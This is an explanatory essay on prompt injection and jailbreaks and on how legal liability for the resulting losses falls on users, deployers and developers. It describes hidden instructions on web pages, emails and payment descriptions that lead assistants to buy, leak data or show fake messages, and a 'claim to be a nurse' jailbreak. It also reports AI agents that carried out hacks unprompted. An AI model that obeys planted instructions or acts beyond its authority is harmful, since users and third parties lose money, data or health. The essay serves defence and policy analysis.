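In a prompt injection, an outsider plants the instructions, whereas the creators of Alien Chat were convicted partly because of instructions they wrote themselves. The user has not bypassed any safeguards, and the person who loses money or privacy has usually done nothing wrong. The outsider deserves most of the blame but is often impossible to find, so the injured person will turn to the companies. Their best defence is that nobody knows how to stop these attacks completely, which is true of the model but much less true of the product around it.

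### Why a model can't keep commands apart from data

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, compares the problem with an older one. Many websites pass what a customer types to a database, using a command language called SQL. In the 1990s attackers found that typing part of a command into an ordinary form could make the database run it, which let them copy or change everything it held. Programmers now prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text, even if it contains a valid command.

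A language model has no such separation. The software joins the deployer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched page into one sequence, and the model calculates

P(next token | instructions + question + page)

Nothing in this calculation marks which tokens the model should treat as instructions. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV asking for approval, and the model may act on it as if the recruiter had written it.

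Developers can make prompt injection rarer by training models to give less weight to instructions in outside text, marking that text as data, and running programs that look for attacks. David C argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, so prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has. He especially doubts filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop the attack completely.

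David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a trusted program that is tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. A hotel porter with a master key is in a similar position if a stranger hands him a convincing note asking him to open a room. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no such check is reliable for them, so a designer should assume that an attacker will sometimes control every tool the model can use. He recommends that while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant that reads emails from strangers could then do only what the company would let a stranger do.

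### A care plan that nobody ordered

Dana, an American shopper, asks the assistant in a retailer's app to summarise an independent seller's page about a kettle. The retailer built the assistant on a rented model and lets it pay with customers' saved cards. The seller has added a line to the page, in white letters on a white background, asking AI assistants to buy its $40 care plan. Dana gets an accurate summary of the kettle. Three weeks later she finds a charge for the care plan on her card statement.

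| What happened | Who could have prevented the loss | How |
|---|---|---|
| The seller added the hidden line | Seller; retailer, if it hosts the page | Leave it out; scan sellers' pages for text that people can't see |
| The app fetched the page | Retailer | Remove invisible text before the model reads the page |
| The model treated the line as an instruction | Developer | Train the model against planted instructions; supply a filter |
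| The assistant paid | Retailer | Block purchases during a summary, or make Dana approve the item and price |
| The charge went through | Retailer; Dana, if she got a receipt | Send a receipt at once and cancel on request |

Only the developer's step lacks a reliable solution. At the payment step, ordinary software can solve the problem completely. If payment requires Dana to press a button that the assistant can't press, the worst result is a strange item in her basket. The retailer can add the button without expertise in language models.

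Most people won't sue over $40, and some won't notice the loss. But if 5,000 shoppers ask about the kettle and the trick works on all of them, the seller takes $200,000. Only the retailer can see that it is selling thousands of care plans to people who never bought a kettle.

### The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers found a more serious version of this problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails and documents to answer questions. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Copilot leak sensitive data even if the worker never opened the email or clicked anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no customers who had been harmed.

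A business that used Copilot couldn't have found or repaired this flaw, but it could have limited the damage by restricting in advance which documents Copilot could search. It is reasonable to expect this of a large company with a security department, but much less so of a dental practice that bought Copilot with its word processor.

### How often planted instructions succeed

Most published figures on defenses against planted instructions come from developers' own tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results from October. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and the Japanese news site TechFeed report Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, and VentureBeat covers its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The security company Gray Swan launched an independent comparison in December, according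 to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions typed by the user | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions in outside content | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios (coding, tools, screen control) | 0.2% in one try; 2.0% within 15 |
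| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 28 scenarios | 0.5% in one try; 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | An attacker program that adapts, in a coding environment | 7.03% in one try; 2.09% with added safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's comparison | 2.3% within 15 tries |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's comparison | 94.3% within 15 tries |

The two results for Opus 4.8 differ by a factor of 14 on a single try, although the model is the same. A company that quotes a success rate without naming the test has therefore said very little. The figures for repeated tries are informative in another way. If each try on Opus 5 were independent, 15 tries would succeed at least once in

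1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%

of cases, but the measured rate was 2.0%. The successes probably cluster in a few weak spots, which a developer can look for and repair.

A perfect score on a security test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its programming tool, Claude Code, in which none of 720 attack runs succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then devised a new attack that worked 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The 720 runs do show that the known attacks rarely work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's newest models already scored at or near the maximum on the commonly used tests, and describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses before wider release. A developer that still relies on an old test has weak evidence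 that it took care.

Gray Swan's results, which range from 2.3% to 94.3%, suggest that a deployer's choice of model matters a great deal. An injured customer could ask why a business picked one of the more vulnerable models, particularly for an assistant that handles money. Safeguards outside the model matter too. Anthropic reported that, in an earlier browser test, its improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A business that rents a model without its developer's added safeguards shouldn't expect the lower figure.

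### What care can mean when prevention is incomplete

The estimate of expected loss used earlier for filters also works for planted instructions. If a shopping assistant reads 10,000 planted pages a year, 0.2% of them work, and the assistant can spend up to $2,000 from each customer's card, the loss could reach

10,000 × 0.002 × $2,000 = $40,000

If somebody then discovers an attack that works 60% of the time, the loss could reach $12 million. With a spending limit of $50, the loss would be $1,000 before the discovery and $300,000 after it. An attacker can change the success rate overnight but can't change a limit that ordinary software enforces. A careful company therefore starts by limiting what the assistant can reach, which costs little.

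The next safeguard is to have a person confirm any action that spends money, sends information out or is hard to undo. This works only if an ordinary program displays the item and the price, because a model that an attacker has manipulated might describe the care plan as postage. Confirmation requests also have to be rare, because people who approve fifty a day stop reading them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a system that records the merchant's terms and what the AI agent agreed to, and halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* that UK payment rules already require active consent at the point of sale, which is largely why fully autonomous shopping agents aren't yet readily available there.

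Logs should include every action the assistant attempted and the outside text exactly as the software fetched it. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed actions can reveal the attack before it works. The company can also use the logs to find everyone else affected by a planted instruction, so that it can warn or refund them.

Warnings do less than the other precautions. Dana can't learn from "AI can make mistakes" that a seller might write instructions to her assistant. A notice that the assistant reads sellers' pages and may act on hidden text would be accurate, but most shoppers could act on it only by giving up the assistant. Warning people after an attack is more useful, because they can cancel cards or change passwords. A quick response by the company also limits losses. Even if repairing the model takes more than a day, the company can switch off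 the assistant's ability to pay within an hour.

Some of the more technical defences can prevent particular kinds of harm completely. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a method called FIDES, which controls the flow of information by fixed rules instead of relying on the model's judgement. Broadly, the software tracks where each piece of information came from and refuses certain actions if an untrusted source has influenced them. Restrictions like these make an assistant less useful, so a company might reasonably leave them out of a tool that only suggests recipes. Some tasks can't tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, and David C says a language model may be the wrong technology for them.

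### Which duties fall to the developer and which to the deployer

Only the developer can train the model, so it should test the model against new attacks, publish the results with enough detail for others to interpret them, tell deployers about weaknesses it knows of, and repair them. It usually can't tell what a deployer has connected to the model. The deployer decided that the assistant could both read strangers' pages and spend customers' money, so it is responsible for setting limits, requiring confirmations and keeping logs. OpenAI has both sets of duties when ChatGPT browses the web for a user, because it is both developer and deployer.

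As with jailbreaks, neither can easily claim to be surprised by prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, lists prompt injection as one reason AI agents act outside their intended scope.

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has told retailers that they are responsible for their AI agents even if another company designed them. Downes reports that the regulator also expects retailers to act quickly when they spot a problem, and that breaches of consumer law can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance mainly concerns misleading information and customers' legal rights. It fits the case of Dana's retailer fairly well, but Downes notes that responsibility is less clear when a general assistant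 such as ChatGPT sends someone to a fraudulent shop.

### Why "the user should have noticed" is a weak defence

Dana had no sign that anything was wrong until she saw the charge. She couldn't see the white letters, the summary she asked for was accurate, and no payment screen appeared.

Some attacks are even harder to spot because the harmful text appears somewhere the user has good reason to trust. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a flaw that their security firm, Blue41, found while testing the online bank's assistant. An attacker could send a customer two cents with planted text in the payment description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant could show a fraudulent message inside the bank's own app, which banks have for years told customers to open instead of trusting links in emails. Mondaq's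 *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* reports a similar flaw in Vincent, a legal research assistant, where a planted passage could put a fake login screen over the chat. Its owner, vLex, fixed the flaw after researchers disclosed it.

The victim may be someone other than the user. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) points out that people who write to someone with an AI agent in their mailbox probably don't know the agent is there. If instructions planted in an email made such an agent forward old messages, the people who wrote those messages would have had no chance to object.

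Companies can assign responsibility by contract. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* reports that the American retailer's terms treat purchases by an authorised AI agent as "transactions authorized by you". The retailer expects customers to review these purchases, though it still accepts returns under its usual policy. In a discussion of Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, the privacy association IAPP suggests that people who send out an AI agent may be the right ones to pursue, because agency law generally makes a principal liable for an agent's conduct.

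Agency law helps an honest outsider who relied on the agent's apparent authority. The seller who planted the line knew that Dana hadn't agreed to anything, so he is in the same position as the customer who dictated a one-dollar price to a car dealer's chatbot. The harder case is an honest shop that receives an order because of a line on somebody else's page. The shop may have sent the goods before anyone notices, and neither the shop nor Dana is at fault. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many such disputes will depend on who can prove what happened, which favours whoever kept good logs.

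The defence is stronger if the user made the loss possible. Someone who switches off confirmations after a clear explanation, or ignores a receipt for a month, can fairly bear some of the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* advises people to give an agent read-only access or a separate account with a small balance. That is good advice, but a retailer that could set the same limit for everyone has little reason to blame a customer for not setting it.

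### No ruling yet on who bears the loss

By early December 2026 there was no known court ruling, settlement or regulator's decision on who must bear a loss caused by a planted instruction, and apparently no lawsuit over such a loss. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

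Planted instructions have caused financial losses. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that in May 2026 somebody used planted text to make xAI's chatbot Grok pass an order to a separate program that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. About $200,000 left the wallet, and the person deleted their account. The second program accepted a message from Grok as sufficient authority to pay, a flaw that a confirmation step would have caught.

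Courts have punished people for planting instructions in legal filings, though no loss resulted. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers about $16,000 for a hidden instruction to its AI system, although the system had flagged and blocked it. In August a Connecticut judge required a man who represented himself to file on paper after finding invisible text addressed to AI reviewers in his filings. The court used no AI to review filings, but the judge wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Both courts knew who had written the text. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* describes lawsuits over break-ins that OpenAI's agents carried out without any outsider's instruction.

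Data-breach law is the closest guide, because it also deals with organisations whose defences an outsider has beaten. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of technology. In 2023, after hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a break-in doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its security was adequate, and it can't avoid paying compensation merely because a criminal caused the harm.

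A company that lost personal data through instructions planted in an email would therefore have only a partial defence. It could show that no model resists every attack, but it would also have to explain why the assistant could send the data to a stranger without anyone's approval. The developer would have its own duty to secure the data if it processed the data on the company's behalf. The company would normally have 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, which is difficult without logs.

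Germany fined Vodafone €30 million for flaws in its customer login process that let outsiders reach the profiles behind customers' phone numbers, and another €15 million for failing to monitor partner agencies, according to the security vendor Salt Security. The login flaws had known solutions, so the case is closer to a deployer leaving out a confirmation step, or never checking the contractor who built its assistant, than to a model following a cleverly worded instruction.

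In 2015 a US federal appeals court rejected the hotel group Wyndham's argument that a hacked company is only a victim, and allowed the Federal Trade Commission to pursue it for unfair practices. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the repeated break-ins weighed against the company. Repeated attacks would likewise weigh against a deployer that leaves its assistant unchanged after the first one succeeds.

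Breach law protects personal data, so it would not get Dana her $40 back. She would have to rely on payment rules. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* explains that American consumers can challenge unauthorised card charges, but that banks say a charge may stand if the customer authorised the AI to buy things. Dana asked only for a summary, so she has a good case. If she had told the assistant to buy the best kettle under $60, and a hidden line had steered it to a bad one, her bank could say that she had authorised the purchase.

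## Dividing the loss between user, business and developer

Dana's bank will either refund her $40 or refuse, but a court that compensates an injury can divide the loss. It often needs to, because the user, the deployer and the developer may all have been careless. Two rules largely determine what the injured person receives. Comparative fault reduces the award by that person's share of the blame, and joint liability can make one company pay the share of another that has no money. American states combine these rules differently, and a new EU law on defective products combines them in its own way.

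### One injury under three American rules

Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot that runs on a model rented from a developer. A man asks how far he can safely raise the dose of his medicine, and the chatbot refuses to answer. He claims to be a nurse, gets a figure, follows it and spends weeks in hospital. A jury puts his loss at $200,000. Of this, $120,000 is economic loss, such as medical bills and missed pay, and $80,000 is non-economic loss, such as pain. The jury assigns 30% of the fault to him for lying and for not calling his doctor. It assigns 50% to the developer, which had known for a year that claiming to be a nurse got around the refusal, and 20% to the pharmacy, which had switched off a filter.

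Jurors set those percentages without a formula, by weighing how careless each party was and how much that carelessness contributed to the injury. Ten percentage points of fault are worth $20,000 here, so both sides have good reason to argue over dated test reports.

Under pure comparative fault, the man recovers everything except his own share:

$200,000 × (1 − 0.30) = $140,000

If both companies can pay, the developer pays $100,000 and the pharmacy pays $40,000. California has used this rule since 1975. Before then, any fault on the claimant's side ended the claim, as Baxter (1992) explained in the California Supreme Court's decision in *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc*.

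Florida also used the pure rule until 2023. Under its current statute, in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), a claimant who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing. According to *Personal Injury Articles*, from the Florida law firm Swope Rodante, 23 other states have a similar rule. The man found 30% at fault would still get $140,000 in Florida. If the jury had put 60% of the fault on him, he would get $80,000 in California and nothing in Florida. Florida would award him $100,000 at 50% fault but nothing at 51%. A misuse argument that would only reduce an award in California can therefore defeat the whole claim in Florida. Florida's rule covers strict liability and product claims as well as negligence, so calling the chatbot a product doesn't avoid it.

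The states also differ on what happens if the pharmacy goes bankrupt. In Florida each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the man gets the developer's $100,000. In California, voters changed the rule in 1986. California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 1431.2* limits each defendant to its own share of non-economic loss but leaves joint liability for economic loss in place. In a negligence claim the developer would owe

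0.70 × $120,000 + 0.50 × $80,000 = $84,000 + $40,000 = $124,000

The injured man bears the missing $16,000, which is the pharmacy's 20% share of the non-economic loss. The developer also pays the pharmacy's $24,000 share of the economic loss and has little hope of recovering it.

| Rule | User 30% at fault | User 30% at fault, pharmacy can't pay | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, full joint liability | $140,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 |
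| California, negligence claim | $140,000 | $124,000 | $80,000 |
| Florida | $140,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The California sum follows the method in DaFonte, where a grape harvester caught the arm of a 15-year-old on his second day at work. The jury put 15% of the fault on him, 45% on his employer and 40% on the manufacturer, with $355,000 of economic loss and $300,000 of non-economic loss. The trial judge's award against the manufacturer was

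0.85 × $355,000 + 0.40 × $300,000 = $421,750

An appeal court then made the manufacturer pay the employer's share of the non-economic loss as well, but the Supreme Court reversed that, leaving a deduction for workers' compensation benefits to be settled later. The boy was cleaning a moving belt by hand despite a sign that warned against touching it, but the machine had no belt guard and, according to some of the evidence, no emergency switch within reach. The jury assigned him only 15% of the responsibility, which is somewhat encouraging for the families of teenagers who ignored a chatbot's warnings.

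Employees can't sue their employers for negligence over such injuries, but the employer's 45% share of the fault still reduced what the boy could recover. An outsider who plants an instruction and disappears would bear a share of the fault in the same way. The injured person would lose that share of the damages for non-economic loss in California, and that share of the whole award in Florida. A Florida defendant has to describe the missing person as specifically as it can and prove that person's fault at trial.

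Florida's rule for dividing fault excludes actions based on an intentional tort. In 1997 the state's Supreme Court relied on that exclusion in ruling that a careless business could not shift part of the fault to the criminal who shot its customer. A 2023 law changed this for property owners. If the 1997 ruling still applies to claims against other defendants, OpenAI could not use Phoenix Ikner's fault to reduce any damages it owed Tiru Chabba's widow.

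All the California figures so far are for negligence claims. In strict product liability claims, California's appeal courts have held every company that supplied the same defective product jointly liable for the whole award. In such a claim, the developer would probably owe $140,000 even if the pharmacy were bankrupt.

The result changes again if the injured person isn't the user. Suppose the man lied to get a dose for his mother, and she ended up in hospital. She wasn't at fault, so her claim isn't reduced, but her son's 30% share of the fault still affects what the companies owe. In Florida they would owe her $140,000, and she would have to pursue her son for the rest. In California they would owe all of her economic loss and 70% of her non-economic loss, a total of $176,000.

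### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. The old law still governs earlier products. This cutoff may cause problems with chatbots, because developers keep changing them. An update brings an older product under the new law only if it is a "substantial modification", which broadly means that it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also adds to the danger. Someone injured in 2027 by a model released in 2025 may therefore still have to use the 1985 law, which doesn't mention software.

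The new law treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. To hold the manufacturer liable, a claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A business that puts its own name on a chatbot counts as a manufacturer, so the pharmacy would be one. The developer could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. According to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*, a business that reconfigures a product can also be treated as its manufacturer. A deployer that downloads an openly published model may have no developer to share liability with, because the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

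The biggest doubt is whether the Directive covers harm caused by words, because its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that introduce it, exclude information from the meaning of "product". In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that a newspaper wasn't defective even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a wrong dose in a chat is also information. The claimant would answer that the dose came from running software, and the recitals describe software as causing damage when it runs. Her argument is stronger if the chatbot worked out a dose for her than if it repeated a sentence from a leaflet.

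Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how the company presented the product, who it is for, how people can be expected to use it, whether it keeps learning after release, and whether it meets safety-relevant cybersecurity rules. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and the recitals give the behaviour of children as an example. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, whereas the Georgia court relied heavily on warnings when it ruled for OpenAI.

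The Directive also helps claimants who can't see inside the product. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, which can include a rule on keeping logs. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the model works. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. The rules help less if a small deployer never kept logs, because it then has nothing to disclose, and the court presumes a defect from missing logs only if the law required them.

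A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere while the product was under the company's control, regardless of what its own staff knew. A developer that can still update its model remains in control of it, so research published after release counts. The developer also can't argue that the defect arose after release if the cause was its own update or its failure to provide one needed for safety.

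Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person, and national laws can't cap the amount. Companies liable for the same injury owe the compensation jointly, then divide it among themselves. A third party's contribution to the injury doesn't reduce the award, but a court may reduce or refuse it because of the injured person's own fault, with no fixed threshold like Florida's 50%.

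### A jailbreak and a planted instruction under the Directive

If the pharmacy's customer lived in an EU country and the new law covered the chatbot, his injury would qualify, and so would the software if the court rejected the argument about information. The main dispute would be over whether the chatbot was defective. The customer broke the terms of use by lying, but a false claim to be a nurse is easy to predict, and the developer had known about this jailbreak for a year. The developer's best argument is that the public can't expect a chatbot to resist every jailbreak, but that carries little weight for such an old one. The customer could also point to any competitor's model that resisted it, although the Directive doesn't let a court find a defect solely because a better product exists.

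The defence that the defect was undiscoverable fails on these facts, and would probably be weak even for a new jailbreak. Developers have said publicly that some jailbreaks will get through, so they would have to argue that they knew of the general weakness but not the particular defect. The court could still reduce the award for the man's own fault. If it cut the award by 30%, and national law compensated his pain in full, the companies would jointly owe him $140,000. If the pharmacy went bankrupt, the developer would have to pay all of it.

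The son is a third party to his mother's claim, so his lie doesn't reduce her award at that last stage unless the law makes her responsible for him. She could recover the full $200,000. The lie may still matter earlier, when the court decides whether the product was defective. In one place the recitals limit foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A victim of someone who jailbroke a chatbot to plan an attack would therefore find it harder to prove a defect than a patient whose son pretended to be a nurse.

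Planted instructions are closer to what the drafters had in mind, since the recitals use an outsider exploiting a cybersecurity weakness as an example of a contribution that doesn't reduce liability. Jonas, who went to hospital after the recipe app called an almond sauce free of nuts, would first claim against the recipe company. The defect could be that the app obeyed text on a web page. The sauce maker's hidden line wouldn't reduce his award, and neither would Mara's failure to read the label, because Jonas isn't responsible for her. The developer could try to avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the app, which read any website unchecked. If that succeeded, the recipe company would have to pay Jonas and could then try to recover the money only from the sauce maker.

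### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. An assistant that followed a planted instruction and deleted someone's only copies of family photographs could be covered. Much of the harm that chatbots cause is not:

- Damage to reputation, such as the false claims about the Munich publishers.
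- Purely financial loss, such as Dana's $40 or Jake Moffatt's air fare.
- Breaches of privacy and discrimination, which other EU laws cover.
- Losses of companies, and damage to property used exclusively for work.

People with these losses keep whatever rights they have in contract, defamation or data protection law. The Directive therefore does little for most people whose cases have reached European courts so far.

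How the loss is divided also depends on national parliaments. Governments must change their own law to implement an EU directive. Until they do, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though judges must read existing law in line with it as far as the wording allows. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished implementing the new Product Liability Directive. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland expected to meet the deadline but had not yet published draft legislation.

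Countries must match the Directive's level of protection exactly, apart from a few permitted choices. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* nevertheless reports diverging interpretations in the draft laws the firm had seen by June 2026. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden dropped "excessive" from the test of how difficult proof must be, which makes the presumptions easier to use. Hungary used one of the permitted choices to restrict the defence of an undiscoverable defect for medicines.

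The Directive binds Northern Ireland but not the rest of the UK, and no significant progress had been reported there by September. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software and AI as products under the UK's own strict liability rules. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

### Laws that were withdrawn or are still proposals

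In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, for claims that the Directive doesn't reach. This AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove ordinary fault claims over AI, for any kind of harm that national law recognised. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), amid a wider retreat from regulation. Someone who loses money through a chatbot's bad advice still has to prove fault under national rules, with no special help over evidence.

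The United States has no equivalent federal law. A Democratic and a Republican senator introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), the bill would apply product liability to developers, including claims for defective design and failure to warn. Deployers who misused the tools and harmed someone would also be liable. Individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general could sue in federal court. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which could matter more to the families suing OpenAI than any other clause. In January 2026, McCarty's *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* still described the bill's effect as conditional on its gaining traction. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before a new Congress begins in January 2027,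 it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to a harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, and repeal Section 230 two years after the act became law. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, as Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

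Nearly all the American rules described above are state law, so a federal statute that overrode state law could void them. Congress has not passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither the president nor the agency has that power. EPIC is right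 that the order can't repeal a state statute, though it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers of the very largest models. It would not affect generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, or protections for children. A negligence claim like the Raines' should therefore survive, and California's AB 316 probably would too. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline, but not the full text, of a proposal under which stricter state laws would also survive.

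Senate negotiators were discussing a duty on companies to design safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The same draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Claimants would want to know whether "AI laws" included ordinary negligence as applied to a chatbot. On 2 December 2026, states were still acting without a comprehensive federal law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but they will face a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

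### What each rule would lead people to do

Legislators can choose strict liability, negligence or a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if its safeguards have passed a recognised test. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing in September that if developers knew they would be liable, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). There is little evidence from chatbots yet to test this prediction, but a hypothetical example can show where the incentives differ.

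Suppose a health chatbot without safeguards would injure 100 people a year, with a loss of $200,000 per injury. A package of safeguards costs $4 million a year and cuts injuries to 40. After the package passes its test, someone publishes a new jailbreak. A further fix costs $500,000 a year and would prevent ten of the remaining injuries, avoiding $2 million in losses. For simplicity, assume strict liability would cover every injury.

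| | Strict liability | Negligence | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer buy the package? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it buy the later fix? | Yes | Yes, if claimants could prove its absence | Not until the test changes |
| Developer's yearly cost | $10.5 million | $4.5 million | $4 million |
| Loss left with injured people | None | $6 million | $8 million |

Negligence works as well as strict liability here only if the truth comes out. If one injured person in five could discover and prove that the developer had skipped the fix, the developer would expect to pay

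0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000

which is less than the fix costs. A company that cared only about money would skip it. Strict liability doesn't depend on finding the careless decision, although claimants still need to show that the product was defective and caused the injury.

Strict liability can also make a useful chatbot unprofitable. If the chatbot earns $9 million a year before these costs, the developer loses $1.5 million under strict liability and makes $4.5 million under negligence. The developer might raise the price, refuse questions about doses, or close the service. Closing it would be right if the chatbot did more harm than good. But the developer might also close a chatbot that did more good than harm, for example by sending thousands of people to a doctor in time, because it gets no credit for those benefits in court.

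Liability for negligence can also discourage testing, because each weakness a developer finds may become evidence for the next claimant. A duty that depends on knowledge discourages monitoring in a similar way. The best argument for a safe harbour is that it rewards testing instead. Texas's AI law has a narrow one, which gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own adversarial testing. Only the state's attorney general can sue under that law, so the defence doesn't affect injured people's claims.

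The weakness of a safe harbour is the test developers must pass to qualify. They would design their safeguards around it, and a new attack can quickly make a pass meaningless, as happened to Claude Code's perfect score. A test of the model also doesn't cover what a deployer connects to it. If the developer's certificate also protected the recipe company from liability, the company would have no financial reason to check the web pages its app reads.

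Strict liability would push deployers towards models with good test results and contracts that require the developer to reimburse them. A small business may lack the power to negotiate such a contract and would need insurance. Negligence would require deployers only to use the limits, filters and logs they already control. The AI Agent Accountability Act, the federal bill on hacking by AI agents, takes a fault-based approach. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would be liable if they knew or should have known of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage.

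The choice of rule probably affects users' behavior least. Few people will take a dangerous dose because they expect to be compensated. Compensation matters more when the loss is financial, so a customer who knows the retailer will refund everything may stop checking receipts. Reducing awards for the claimant's own fault deals with this and can be combined with any of the three rules. A reduction makes more sense than Florida's bar, under which a developer that is 49% at fault for a serious injury may pay nothing.

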